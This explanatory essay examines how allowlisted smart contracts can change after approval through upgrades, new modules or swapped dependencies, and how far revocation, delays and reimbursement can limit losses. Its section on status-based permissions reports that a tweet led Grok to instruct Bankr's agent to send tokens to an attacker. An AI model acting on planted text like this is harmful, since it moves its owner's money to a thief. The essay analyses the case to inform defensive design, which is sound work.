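OpenZeppelin's *GnoSwap Extended Audit* describes an exchange built this way. Its pools, router and staking system each have their own proxy and implementation, and the exchange can upgrade each one separately without changing the public entry points. Developers whose applications use the exchange don't have to change anything after an upgrade. An allowlist entry for the proxy also remains valid after every upgrade. So does a token allowance, since the token contract records only the proxy's address as the spender.

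Anyone who can replace the implementation can therefore take whatever the proxy holds or has permission to collect. In 2026 an attacker obtained the deployer key of Wasabi Protocol, whose vaults pooled customers' deposits. According to Value The Markets' *Security Breach Hits Wasabi Protocol Resulting in Major Asset Losses*, the attacker used the key to install a malicious upgrade and empty the vaults, causing losses of more than $5 million. The security firm BlockSec considers such attacks increasingly common and notes that audits seldom cover them. Any audit of the Wasabi code would have examined the version that the attacker then replaced.

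Token holders can upgrade some contracts by vote. *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* (White) describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that was winding down. That bought enough votes to take control of two applications whose contracts held $9.5 million. The attacker took $1.8 million before the people running Neutron and a connected blockchain paused both chains.

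An ordinary account on the allowlist, such as a supplier's, may gain code after it is approved, because EIP-7702 lets the owner, or a thief who has the owner's key, attach code to it. Tomlin (2026), in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, reports that the October 2026 theft from the exchange Binance relied partly on attaching code this way. The attacker appears to have published a sweeper contract, which empties accounts, and used it against at least one address.

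### A new module at Socket

Some services add code to a contract instead of replacing it. Socket helps applications move tokens between blockchains, and its users give token allowances to a contract called the Socket Gateway. The Gateway runs separate modules for different exchanges and bridges, and an administrator can attach new ones. A new module can draw on every allowance users have already given the Gateway.

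On 16 January 2024 an attacker used a newly attached module to take about $3.3 million from users' wallets. According to Socket's post-mortem, the module let the caller specify a token and the data for a call without validating either. The attacker requested a swap of zero tokens and supplied data that called `transferFrom` on token contracts. The token contracts accepted the call because it came from the Gateway, as USDC had accepted the calls from RubicProxy.

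Socket attached the version of the module from before the review instead of the reviewed one. Its procedure required developers to publish a module first and an administrator to attach it afterwards, and somebody mixed up the two versions. If a customer had asked, Socket could have truthfully said that it reviewed new modules.

The theft came three days after the module was attached, according to Coinlive's *Detailed explanation of the Socket attack incident* and Rekt's *Socket*. Socket's post-mortem doesn't give the interval. Rekt's article adds that two security firms had audited Socket's contracts, but neither had seen the new code. The attacker stole the funds in two transactions, at 19:11 and 19:13 UTC. Socket noticed at 19:19, after the attacker had finished, and had paused the affected modules by 19:25.

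CertiK's *Socket Tech Incident Analysis* counts 230 wallets that lost money, including one that lost $656,000. Their owners had done nothing that week to increase their exposure. The wallet makers Rainbow and Zeal also used Socket, but their customers avoided losses because both approved only the exact amount of each transfer, according to Blockworks' *Socket Tech security breach affects multiple dapps and wallets*. That left no allowance for a module added later to use.

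### A missing check at LI.FI

Six months later, much the same thing happened at LI.FI, which also finds routes across exchanges and bridges. Its main contract is made up of modules called facets, many of which use a shared library that can call any outside contract. According to LI.FI's *Security Incident Report 16th July*, all the other facets checked these calls against a list of approved contracts and functions, but a newly added one did not. An attacker could therefore make LI.FI's contract call any token and take tokens from anyone who had given the contract an allowance. LI.FI attributes the missing check to one person's mistake in overseeing the deployment.

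Unlike Rubic's allowlist, which contained a bad entry, LI.FI's may have been correct, but the new facet did not check it. The design was weak because each new module had to include its own check. *Lack of a whitelist check*, a finding by the security firm Zellic, describes a similar weakness in a contract that creates investment vaults. The contract does not check whether the places a vault invests in are on the approved list, because the vault itself checks later. Zellic rated the finding high severity because a future upgrade of the vault could remove the only check.

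LI.FI estimates the loss at $11.6 million from 153 wallets. The article *LI.FI Bridge Hack could have been $24.5M USD!* calculates that the attacker could have taken $24.5 million through existing allowances, so the attacker took roughly half of the exposed money.

Accounts of the timing differ. LI.FI reports that the attacker gained access to users' wallets within minutes of the facet's deployment, while CoinDesk's *DeFi Protocol LI.FI Struck by $8M Exploit* (2024) quotes the security firm Decurity, which dated the deployment to five days before the attack. Both could be right if LI.FI, like Socket, published new code before attaching it. An attacker could then have studied the facet for days and exploited it as soon as it became active, but neither source confirms this.

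The flaw also exposed any part of a limited allowance that a trade left unspent. If a trade used 300 USDC of a 1,000 USDC approval, an attacker could have taken the remaining 700 USDC as easily as under an unlimited approval, because a token contract treats the two alike apart from the amount. LI.FI also says that the flaw affected only unlimited allowances and that its own software requests limited ones by default. It probably means that a limited allowance is safe if the trade uses all of it.

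No AI agent took part in either theft, but an old allowance to the Socket Gateway, LI.FI or RubicProxy would have exposed an agent's wallet.

### Replaceable dependencies

A contract's behaviour can also change while its own code and modules stay the same, if someone replaces another contract it relies on.

Bitmor, a service on the blockchain Base, let users schedule regular bitcoin purchases. Users gave its contract an allowance to spend their USDC, and an operator's wallet triggered each purchase through the exchange Uniswap. Revoke.cash's *Bitmor Hack* reports that attackers took control of the operator's wallet on 25 May 2026 and pointed the contract at a malicious replacement for Uniswap, which pulled USDC from the wallets of users with active plans. The attackers took only about $7,000, most of it within two hours, and returned that evening to target users who had not yet revoked their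 allowances.

The sum is small, but the arrangement closely resembles an autonomous agent's. Bitmor's program spent other people's money on a schedule through one approved exchange. The wallet that ran the program needed permission to start purchases, but it could evidently also choose which exchange they went through. If Bitmor had given that second permission to a different key, the thieves could have made purchases at the wrong time but couldn't have taken the money this way.

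The part that is replaced can also be a source of information the contract relies on. Ostium, a futures exchange, paid traders' winnings from a vault funded by other customers and relied on outside price reports for assets such as bitcoin. In July 2026 an attacker submitted false prices, opened positions with bitcoin at $5,000 and closed them in the same transaction at $60,000. Xakep's *Протокол Ostium потерял 23 миллиона долларов за 5 минут* (2026) puts the loss at $23.75 million. An update to the contract that verified the reports, made 151 days earlier, had added several administrators, including the attacker's address. Xakep notes that nobody has yet explained how the attacker passed the signature check, so the link between the update and the theft is likely but unproven.

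Ostium had commissioned six audits, two of them from Zellic. In its second audit, eight months before the theft, Zellic warned that a compromised forwarder, a component that passes messages to Ostium's contracts, would be dangerous. According to Xakep, Ostium fixed the specific example in the report but not the wider problem. Ostium also excluded the price-delivery contract from its bug bounty programme, on the grounds that it trusted the contract's operators.

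Replacing a dependency may not end the old one's access. CodeHawks' *Approval not revoked when changing router* (2024) describes an investment contract that gives its router an unlimited allowance. When the managers choose a new router, the contract gives it an unlimited allowance too, but doesn't cancel the old one's. After three changes, four routers could take the contract's tokens. CodeHawks, a platform for competitive audits, classed the finding as low severity. That seems lenient, since managers might replace a router because they have found something wrong with it.

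### Who the owner is trusting

An owner who approves a changeable contract trusts more than the code that is there on the day. One can write the full set of trusted contracts and people as T(e), where e is the entry, and build it up in steps:

1. Put e in the set.
2. For each contract in the set, add everyone who can change its code or settings.
3. For each contract in the set, add every contract it runs code from, sends money to or takes information from.
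4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new.

For a customer of Ostium's vault, T(e) included the price verifier and each of its administrators. For a user of Socket, it included the administrator who attached modules and whoever prepared the files for that administrator. At Neutron, it included anyone who could spend $20,200.

A value marked "immutable" in a contract's code can still change if the contract is upgradeable. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed an upgradeable contract for settling disputes that finds its source of outside information through a "finder", a registry of addresses. The code marks the link to this registry as immutable, but an upgrade can replace the code, including the link. Even if the link stays the same, the customer has to trust whoever controls the registry's contents.

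An entry is riskier when it depends on more parties, because an attacker often needs to compromise only one of them. For example, if an entry depends on five independent parties and each has a 2% chance of losing control of its key in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. Real keys aren't independent, and an administrator may need several signatures to act, which makes the danger smaller. Still, an entry with an excellent operator can be a poor choice if it depends on several other contracts with their own operators.

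### Permissions that depend on a status

Even if an approved contract stays the same, an agent's own permissions can change if a rule refers to a status the agent may acquire later. For example, a company might let an agent trade larger sums once the agent holds a "premium" account. Anyone who can grant that status can then widen the agent's permissions without changing the rule.

In early May 2026 this happened to a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's AI model. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions from written messages, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr's developer said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI do not. Grok replied to strangers from its X account, so its replies could become payment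 instructions.

By default, the wallet could make only limited transfers. According to MEXC, a Bankr Club Membership token removed that restriction and allowed transfers, swaps and other blockchain actions. The membership was an NFT, a unique token that the blockchain records as belonging to one address. After the wallet held it, the attacker posted a message that led Grok to tell Bankr's agent to send the attacker tokens, and the agent sent them.

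Reports disagree on who put the membership token in Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* and a report from MEXC all say the attacker sent it as a gift. CryptoSlate writes only that the attacker found the token in the wallet beforehand. The gift version is better supported, although the three reports may all draw on the same posts on X. The difference matters little for the design of the permission, because anyone can normally send an NFT to any address without the recipient's agreement. Possession of one is therefore weak evidence that an owner wanted an agent to have more power.

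The attacker took 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency, worth between $150,000 and $200,000 according to the reports. Bankr's developer announced that 80% had been returned. The remaining 20% was still in dispute, and the developer planned to discuss it with DRB holders.

A similar fault cost the company TrustedVolumes $6.7 million the same month, with no AI agent involved. According to Halborn's *Month in Review*, the company's contract accepted trade orders from signers on an approved list but didn't restrict who could add to the list, so the attacker added themself. An owner reviewing a rule of the form "allow if X" should therefore ask who can make X true, and treat them all as able to grant the permission. Bankr could have required the wallet's owner to accept the membership before it took effect, though it isn't clear who owned a wallet that only an AI model operated.

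### Approving only fixed code

The simplest remedy is to approve only contracts that nobody can change. Such a contract has no upgradeable proxy, no way to attach modules and no settings that redirect money, and the same is true of everything it depends on. T(e) then contains no people, and the owner can check the code once and rely on the result as long as outside conditions such as prices don't matter.

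The drawback is that nobody can repair such a contract. Ekubo, a decentralised exchange, had written special routers to make swaps cheaper on Ethereum and Arbitrum. According to Revoke.cash's *Ekubo Hack*, Ekubo chose not to have them audited because it considered them low risk. On 5 May 2026 attackers discovered that adding extra data to the end of a swap request could make a router take tokens from someone else's wallet. They took about $1.42 million from users who had given the routers allowances. Bankless reports that the attackers used about 85 transactions and that one victim lost most of the total.

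Unlike Socket, which had switched off its module, Ekubo could not switch off its routers. It could only publish a new router and tell users to revoke their allowances, as quoted by ForkLog. MEXC also reports that redeployment was the only available fix. The old routers remain vulnerable, and anyone who still has an allowance to one can lose tokens they receive in the future. Ekubo's core contracts and the money in its pools were unaffected.

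Ekubo responded by trying to make allowances shorter-lived. Coinlive reports that its website would support swaps only from wallets that can approve and spend in one transaction, so that no allowance is left over. The day after the theft, Ekubo's founder drafted *ERC-8255* (Salem, 2026), a standard under which an ordinary `approve` call would create an allowance that automatically expires after a maximum period set by the token contract.

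Salem's *ERC-8255* proposed making token allowances expire. A commenter in its discussion thread pointed out that many existing contracts approve another contract once, when they are created, and assume that the allowance lasts forever. These contracts would stop working if the allowance expired, and the immutable ones couldn't be adapted. Salem then revised the draft so that a token could exempt chosen spenders from expiry. That keeps old contracts running, but if the token's administrator picks the exemptions, everyone must trust the administrator. Another commenter doubted that expiry would help much, since projects that dislike friction could set the longest possible period.

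### Pinning the code

An owner who can't avoid changeable contracts can make approval depend on the code as well as the address. A hash function turns a program of any length into a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, no other program shares. Ethereum provides an instruction, `EXTCODEHASH`, that returns the fingerprint of the code at an address. The owner records the fingerprint h at approval, and the rule becomes: allow a call to address a only if

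hash(code at a) = h

This check alone catches almost no upgrades. When an administrator installs a new implementation behind a proxy, the proxy's own code and fingerprint stay the same. The Socket Gateway's code also didn't change when it gained a module, nor did the Bitmor contract's when it received a new exchange address. The rule must therefore also compare the implementation's address and fingerprint, those of any module the call can reach, and every stored setting that could redirect the money. That list is long for a contract with dozens of modules, and outside dependencies add to it.

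If a server compares fingerprints before it signs, the administrator can still upgrade the contract before the network processes the transaction. A smart account can avoid this problem by comparing the fingerprints in the same transaction as the call.

Neither version of pinning protects an existing allowance. In the Socket and LI.FI thefts, pinning could only have stopped an agent from starting new trades through the altered contract. Pinning works best for an agent that, like Rainbow's and Zeal's customers, leaves no unused allowance behind.

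The operator can use fingerprints too. If Socket's administrator had compared the module's fingerprint with that of the reviewed version, the mix-up would have been obvious before anyone attached the module.

The drawback is that each legitimate upgrade blocks the agent until somebody reviews the new code. Ekubo's *Yul Router*, the documentation for its newer router, suggests how often this could happen. One audit covered the code as of 6 July 2026. The developers added a new type of swap two days later and three more features by 27 July, so an owner who wanted audited code had to wait for these additions or do without them. A further review finished covering the current release on 1 October.

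Ekubo also tells developers to take the router's address from their installed version of its software package rather than from a web page, so that the address stays compatible with how the package encodes swaps. But if an agent's allowlist updated automatically from the package, whoever published the package could add an entry to the allowlist.

If a contract's code changes while the agent has a deposit there, a strict fingerprint check also blocks the withdrawal. The owner could make an exception for withdrawals to the agent's own wallet, as long as the call sends no money and leaves no allowance. The new code might not return the deposit, but the attempt wouldn't put any more money at risk.

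### Watching for changes and requiring delays

Upgrades normally leave a public record on the blockchain, so an owner can have software watch for them and suspend the contract's allowlist entry. How much this helps depends on how long the attacker waits between the upgrade and the theft. One of the longest waits was at DxSale, which locks up a project's tokens until an agreed date. According to AMBCrypto's *DxSale hit by $7.3 mln exploit as claims of insider involvement rise*, ownership of its old locking contracts had moved to contracts with unpublished code nearly nine months before the theft.

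| Service | What changed | Time from the change to the theft |
|---|---|---|
| LI.FI | New module | Minutes, by LI.FI's account; Decurity dated the deployment five days earlier |
| Socket | New module | Three days |
| Ostium | Price verifier and its administrators | 151 days |
| DxSale | Ownership of the locking contracts | Nearly nine months |

A daily check would have been in time for every case except LI.FI, but only if the person who received the alert had understood it, which would have been hard. A new administrator's address on a price verifier looks like routine maintenance, and Ostium itself apparently noticed nothing wrong for five months. An owner who suspended an entry after every unexplained change would have avoided three of these thefts, but would also have suspended many entries over harmless changes.

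A compulsory delay between the announcement of an upgrade and its taking effect gives everyone time to react. To be useful, the delay D must be longer than the time needed to leave:

D > w + r + x

Here w is the longest time before the owner's software notices the announcement, r is the time the owner takes to decide, and x is the time needed to withdraw the money. If the software checks every hour, the owner may take 60 hours to respond because of a weekend away, and the pool takes seven days to pay withdrawals, the total is 229 hours, or about nine and a half days. With an upgrade delay of 48 hours, this owner's deposit would be under the new code for about seven and a half days. For a router that holds no deposits, x is only the time needed to cancel an allowance.

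The delay has to cover every change that could redirect money. At Bitmor the attackers changed a setting, so a delay on upgrades alone wouldn't have slowed them. The delay also has to allow for emergencies, since thieves could exploit a flaw while a service waits ten days to repair it. Socket's quick response suggests that an operator could be allowed to switch a module off immediately but required to wait before attaching one.

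Whether fixed or upgradeable code is the better choice depends on what the contract does with the money. Fixed code suits a router because an agent that approves exact amounts can switch from a faulty router to its replacement without leaving funds or unused allowances behind. In a lending pool that holds deposits for months, a flaw in fixed code could lock up or expose the whole deposit with nobody able to intervene. An upgradeable pool is probably safer to allowlist if its upgrade delay is longer than the withdrawal time, even though this means trusting the people who can upgrade it.

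## What can be undone after a permission is withdrawn

*Revocation*, the withdrawal of a permission, stops later use of that permission but doesn't by itself reverse anything that has already happened. An owner who discovers a bad allowlist entry can often remove it within minutes, but removing it doesn't return money already sent.

An expansion of the permitted set is *hard to reverse* if withdrawing it at the moment of discovery leaves users unable to recover most of what it exposed. Let E be the money that the expansion exposed, and A the amount that users can get back within a stated time after the withdrawal. The expansion is hard to reverse if

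A < E / 2

E covers only the money that the new permission put at risk. Suppose an agent with 1 million USDC may put up to 50,000 into a new pool, puts in the full amount, and gets back 10,000. The entry was hard to reverse, even though the owner lost only 4% of the total. A excludes compensation paid by someone else, because that moves a loss without reversing it. The time limit depends on the owner, since a company that must pay wages on Friday can't wait as long as a pension fund.

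How much a revocation protects can also change from one day to the next. Someone who revoked an allowance to the Socket Gateway the day before the theft lost nothing, but someone who revoked it a day later could protect only what was left in the wallet.

### Final settlement

A bank can correct a mistaken payment because it controls its own records and can ask the recipient's bank to do the same. A blockchain has no operator who can do this, and Marino and Juels explain that nobody can erase a transaction once enough of the network's computers have accepted it. The people who run those computers could agree to override a result, as Ethereum's did after a large theft in 2016, but this is extremely rare.

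Withdrawing an agent's permission doesn't reverse a mistaken transfer any more than it reverses a theft. Cutting off Lobstar Wilde's access to its wallet after the $450,000 tip wouldn't have returned the tokens, which only the recipient could have sent back.

Trades are final too, but an owner can often trade back. If an agent wrongly buys 10,000 USDC worth of ether, the owner can sell the ether the same day and lose only the fees and any change in price. This works as long as somebody will buy the asset at a fair price. The token in the attacker's pool is worthless, so the owner in that example would recover nothing.

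### Positions that nobody will redeem or buy

A lending pool can't pay out money it has lent. The cash available for withdrawals is the total deposited minus the total borrowed. When borrowers have taken all the deposits, withdrawals fail, even if the agent's policy engine permits them and every borrower can repay. Cryptopolitan's *Morpho Labs co-founder dismisses claims of illiquidity in vaults* (2025) reports that Merlin Egalite, a co-founder of the lending service Morpho, made this point to impatient lenders in November 2025.

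Pools usually raise their interest rates when cash runs short, to persuade borrowers to repay and to attract new deposits, but this doesn't always work. Borrowers took all the cash in a pool run by Sky, the project behind the stablecoin USDS, leaving almost nothing to withdraw for weeks. Sky raised the annual interest rate to its 50% ceiling with little effect, according to Protos' *USDS stakers drain Sky liquidity pool in 24 seconds*. Sky's founder, Rune Christensen, whose loans made up about half of the pool's $158.7 million in assets, then repaid $3 million. Depositors and bots withdrew all of it in 24 seconds, and one user probably took $1.58 million.

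Someone who checked that pool once an hour would have seen no cash either time. Software that watches every block has an advantage, but its speed only affects who gets the cash, not how much there is.

Depositors can sometimes sell their claims instead of redeeming them. Claims on the Sky pool traded at about 88 cents on the dollar, so selling at that price meant a loss of about 12%. By the definition above, such a position is still easy to reverse if the market can absorb the whole amount. A large sale would push the price down, as it did for the agent that traded 100,000 USDC in a small pool.

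Other services delay withdrawals on purpose. A withdrawal queue pays customers in order as cash comes in, and a lock-up holds their deposits until a fixed date. An owner can plan for a lock-up before approving an entry, but a queue may take much longer than expected. In both cases the deposit remains exposed to the service's losses after the owner decides to withdraw it.

### Claims that other people acquire

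Other people may gain rights to the money between an entry's approval and its removal, most commonly through an ordinary loan. When a vault manager approves a lending market, the vault's money goes to borrowers who post the collateral that the market accepts. The manager can later stop new lending by setting the vault's limit for that market to zero, but borrowers can normally keep their existing loans for as long as they meet the terms.

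Holders can also sell their claims. When Christensen repaid the $3 million, a bot bought discounted claims on the Sky pool and redeemed about $910,000 in the same block. Nearly a third of the repayment therefore went to a new buyer while existing depositors were still waiting.

### Why pooled funds are worse

An owner who approves a bad allowlist entry for their own agent bears the whole loss. With pooled funds, a manager's decision binds every depositor, including those who have never heard of the market the manager approved. How much each depositor loses also depends on who takes their money out first.

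Suppose a vault owes its depositors 100 million USDC and has lent 20 million of it in a market that will repay nothing. If everyone shares the loss, each depositor loses 20%. But if the vault still counts the bad loan at full value, depositors with 60 million of claims can withdraw 60 million in cash. That leaves 20 million to pay the other 40 million of claims, so the remaining depositors lose 50% and those who left lose nothing.

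More generally, if the vault has total claims N and a loss L, and depositors withdraw W at full value, those who stay lose the fraction

L / (N − W)

| Withdrawn at full value | Remaining claims | Remaining sound assets | Value of each dollar claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 80 million | 80 cents |
| 40 million | 60 million | 40 million | 67 cents |
| 60 million | 40 million | 20 million | 50 cents |
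| 80 million | 20 million | 0 | 0 |

Depositors have good reason to withdraw at the first rumour, even if they expect the market to recover, because they give up some interest but avoid the risk of losing their whole deposit.

A manager can prevent this by writing off the bad loan immediately. Depositors with 60 million of claims would then receive 48 million, and the other 40 million of claims would be backed by 32 million, so both groups would have 80 cents on the dollar. But it is hard to know how much to write off. If the failed market later repaid half its debt, the depositors who stayed would share 42 million, more than their original claims, at the expense of those who left. Investment funds sometimes avoid this with a side pocket. They pay departing customers for their share of the sound assets and give everyone a separate claim on whatever the bad ones return.

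### How Stream Finance failed

Stream Finance, an investment service that failed in November 2025, is a well-documented example of these problems, although no AI agent was involved. A vault manager's list of approved markets works much like an agent's allowlist, and an agent that moved deposits among the same markets would have had the same trouble withdrawing them.

Customers gave Stream dollars or other assets and received tokens that earned a return. The token for USDC deposits, xUSD, advertised 18% a year while Aave, the largest lending service of this kind, paid 4.8%. Omelchenko, in *How Stream Finance’s Collapse Exposed DeFi’s Looping Yield Bubble*, calls Stream's methods largely a black box. Stream also borrowed heavily against its own xUSD. One lender was Elixir, which issued a dollar token called deUSD.

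On 28 October Schlag, who leads the rival service Yearn, published a warning about these loans, reporting that Stream and Elixir were creating each other's tokens in a loop and that Stream had used the same $1.9 million of USDC to create about 14.5 million xUSD. Stream's founder replied the next day that all positions outside its main wallet were "fully liquid immediately." Customers rushed to withdraw on 3 November, after a theft at an unrelated exchange frightened the market. That night Stream announced that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million, and it suspended withdrawals and deposits (The Block, *Stream Finance halts withdrawals and deposits after $93 million loss disclosed*, 2025). xUSD fell from $1.26 to as little as $0.16.

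Sources disagree about how much of Stream's money this was. DL News puts it at about 17% of the assets entrusted to Stream. Inabinet, in *Bankrupt Yield Fund 'Stream Finance' Commences Liquidation Process*, puts it at roughly half of user deposits. The lower figure may be a share of a total that includes borrowed money as well as customers' deposits.

### Which managers had approved Stream's token

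Lending services such as Morpho, Euler and Silo let outside managers, known as curators, decide what collateral to accept. Protos' *Stream Finance meltdown* lists the managers whose vaults or markets had lent against xUSD or Elixir's tokens:

| Manager | Exposure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Telos Consilium | About $124 million | Outside analysts; Telos published no total |
| MEV Capital | About $34 million | Its own statement |
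| Re7 Labs | $14.65 million through xUSD and $12.75 million through Elixir's tokens | Its own statement |
| Varlamore | Over $19 million | Silo's report |
| Mithras | $2.3 million | Silo's report |

These are amounts at risk, and the final losses may be smaller. The Defiant's *Contagion Fears Loom as Stream Finance Discloses $93 Million Loss* reports the same analysts' estimate that Stream owed lenders $285 million, including $190 million to Telos and Elixir. The analysts warned that there could be more.

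Trading Strategy's *TelosC Stream USDT0 vault on Euler on Plasma* listed one of Telos's vaults at $90.7 million in November 2025, down from a peak of $115 million. Its listed three-month volatility of 0.5% made the vault look safe, but depositors could learn very little from that figure about whether Stream could repay, because a vault that counts its loans at face value will report smooth returns until somebody writes the loans off.

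### What depositors could and could not withdraw

People who had deposited directly with Stream could not withdraw anything after the announcement. Lenders in the affected markets were legally and technically allowed to withdraw, but several markets had no cash because borrowers had borrowed all of it.

When a loan's collateral loses value, a lending market normally liquidates the loan by letting outsiders repay it and take the collateral at a discount. This requires an up-to-date price. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, criticised lending services for using price feeds that nobody could change, because a loan can look healthy at a fixed price long after its collateral has collapsed. Liquidations at Silo remained frozen, and Telos, hoping Stream would repay, adjusted its interest rates to avoid forcing one. According to Protos, Telos held 97 million xUSD, by then worth about $15 million. Selling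 it all at that price would have recovered about 12% of the estimated $124 million, and a sale of that size would have lowered the price further. By the definition above, approving these markets was hard to reverse.

The shortage also affected services with no xUSD. Gauntlet, the risk manager for the lending service Compound, reported no exposure to the token but still paused three markets because cash for Elixir's tokens was running out. Elixir had redeemed about 80% of deUSD for holders other than Stream, according to Threshold Network's *Elixir deUSD Morpho Vault Incident Postmortem* (2025). On 6 November it switched off redemptions for everyone else. Elixir said in a statement quoted by Web3 Is Going Just Great (2025) that Stream might otherwise cash in deUSD before repaying its loan. Elixir also claimed to be the only creditor with the right to redeem from Stream at a dollar, which Protos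 thinks made the rush to withdraw worse.

Some depositors who left early lost nothing. Part of the reserves behind USDp, another dollar token, sat in a vault that MEV Capital managed on the Avalanche blockchain. The vault had lent a significant portion of its money against xUSD. Cooper Labs' *Emergency Guardians* reports that when Stream stopped answering messages, USDp's operators exchanged the whole holding for USDC and took no loss. This was the right decision for USDp's holders, but it left the vault's remaining depositors with the bad loans.

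MEV Capital wrote off some of its losses about a week later. On 12 November it removed a market for Elixir's tokens from its main Ethereum vault, which cost depositors 3.6%, according to Threshold Network. The next day it removed an xUSD market from a vault on the blockchain Arbitrum, and depositors there lost about $600,000 of the roughly $5 million remaining, or 12%. That is close to the $700,000 in Entropy's *Stream Finance (XUSD) Situation and Impact Assessment*, which covers losses on Arbitrum. The word "remaining" suggests that some depositors had already withdrawn money from that vault at full value. If so, their withdrawals increased the percentage lost by those who stayed.

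### How the managers defended themselves

MEXC's *Re7 Labs merilis laporan tentang dampak de-pegging xUSD* summarises Re7 Labs' own published account. Re7 said that Stream's chief executive had assured it that Stream was financially stable. It also said it had started reducing its exposure after finding that borrowers using Elixir's tokens as collateral appeared to be connected to Stream. Re7 set its limits for xUSD markets to zero and moved money out of them. Stream repaid part of its debt on one blockchain and $7 million on another.

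These steps worked where the borrower was still able and willing to pay. They helped much less with the roughly $13.1 million that Re7's vaults had at stake with Stable Labs, whose dollar token also lost its value that week. Re7 asked Stable Labs for cash so that depositors could withdraw, but got no reply.

Euler Labs, which develops Euler, argued that the managers appeared to have acted in good faith. Several had lost money in their own markets, and the companies behind the failed tokens had well-known teams and major investors. This is plausible, but good faith doesn't make a position easier to leave. A manager who relies on a borrower's reassurance still doesn't know whether the borrower can repay on demand, and managers had six days after Schlag's warning to find out.

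Morpho's Paul Frambot and Euler's Michael Bentley defended the wider system by noting that each market is separate, so markets that didn't accept the failing tokens took no losses from them. Frambot also pointed out that customers had withdrawn less from Morpho than from other services, but critics replied that some customers may have been unable to withdraw.

The separation protected many depositors, but it depended on somebody choosing the right markets, and Euler later acknowledged that its success was partly luck. The markets that Euler's token holders managed had no direct exposure to Stream, though they had nearly accepted assets linked to Elixir. The token holders' main risk adviser had endorsed that plan, but another adviser raised the alarm.

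### What lenders have recovered

Lenders who accepted Elixir's tokens as collateral have done comparatively well. Inabinet's *Elixir Launches USDC Recovery Portal for Lenders Impacted by Stream Insolvency* describes an offer of about 80% of their money. In return, they had to give up all claims against Elixir, Euler and certain managers, as well as the right to join a class action. K3 Capital, one of the affected managers, had earlier threatened to sue Elixir over an alleged fraud.

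Elixir had originally promised a full dollar for every token. Threshold Network also wrote on 19 November that Elixir had already paid most claims, which is hard to reconcile with a settlement still being on offer later. Inabinet's figure is probably the better guide to what lenders could expect, because it comes with the terms they had to accept. If they did receive 80%, lending against Elixir's tokens wasn't hard to reverse for an owner who could wait some months, but it was hard for one who needed the money in November.

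Lenders who accepted xUSD as collateral have had to wait longer. In December 2025, Stream's original founders sued Caleb McMeans and Ryan DeMattia. According to The Defiant's *Stream Finance Files Lawsuit Against 0xlaw McMeans*, the complaint alleges that DeMattia lost money on a personal loan and used Stream's assets to cover it. McMeans, who had taken over Stream in January 2025, has said he learned of the loss only shortly before the announcement.

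In May 2026, after six months of silence, Stream announced that a new company would collect its remaining assets, sell them and pay creditors. A restructuring specialist quoted in the press expected it to avoid a formal bankruptcy. Avoiding one could be quicker and cheaper, but would mean less scrutiny of what happened before the collapse. By late June the company was asking creditors to submit their details through an online form, according to The Defiant's *Stream Finance Starts Collecting Creditor Claims in Step Toward 'Global Resolution'*. The article still put the frozen deposits at roughly $160 million and the debts to lenders at $285 million.

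In July 2026, eight months after Stream had stopped paying, Trading Strategy's *TelosC Surge USDC* listed redemptions from one of Telos's vaults as "Open". The vault's contract still allowed withdrawals, but the same page carried a warning that the vault probably had no cash and that depositors could lose everything.

### Freezes, card disputes and bank reimbursement

A few remedies can recover money after a payment, but each depends on a company or authority with power over the money or the parties.

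Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address and sometimes confiscate them, as Marino and Juels note. The issuer decides whether to do so, often at the request of the police or a court. It must act before the thief swaps the tokens for something no issuer controls, such as ether. After the Lighter theft, the swap took only minutes. A freeze leaves the tokens at the thief's address, so the victim gets nothing until the issuer or a court arranges a return. The authorities get another chance if the thief tries to cash out through an exchange, which can block the account. None of this would have helped most of Stream's lenders, whose money went to a borrower under the market's own rules.

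An owner whose agent pays by card has more time to reverse a payment. The cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card, which can recover the money from the seller under the card network's rules. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act gives consumers 60 days from the statement to dispute a credit card charge in writing, and the bank generally has up to 90 days to resolve the dispute. The law covers unauthorised charges and goods that never arrived, but it gives little help if the seller delivered what the agent ordered and the owner didn't want it.

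Some countries also require banks to reimburse victims of fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to repay up to £85,000 per claim to consumers whom fraudsters tricked into sending a bank transfer. The victim has 13 months to claim, the bank should normally pay within five working days, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The scheme covers only transfers between British bank accounts, so it doesn't cover an agent's payment from a blockchain wallet.

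Revoking permission can also affect reimbursement. Under Regulation E, an American rule, a transfer from a consumer's bank account generally counts as authorised if it was made by someone the consumer gave access to the account, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. How the rule applies to AI agents isn't settled, but an owner who cuts off an agent would be wise to tell the bank as well as change the agent's settings.

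### Compensation and insolvency

A company can repay its customers from its own money, as Rubic promised to do, but the company or its investors then take the loss. Whether it can afford this depends on the size of the theft. In 2025 the median theft was $1.3 million and the average was $19.5 million, according to figures from the analytics firm TRM Labs cited in Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026). Many companies could cover a theft of the median size, but fewer could survive the largest ones.

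Where token holders control the money, they often vote on compensation, so the people who would pay are the ones who decide. After Stream's collapse, a post on Euler's forum, *Request for a Formal Governance Proposal Regarding Compensation for Users*, asked for a vote on several options, such as covering part of the losses from Euler's treasury or putting future revenue into a recovery fund. The post argued that doing nothing would hurt Euler's reputation. Most replies supported a vote, but one commenter claimed that some of the biggest token holders would reject any compensation.

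Euler Labs welcomed a vote, said it wouldn't take part, and argued against paying. It reasoned that if lenders knew Euler would cover their losses, they would put their money wherever the interest was highest and ignore the risk. This is a serious objection to a standing guarantee but a weaker one to a single payment, though lenders might reasonably expect another payment next time.

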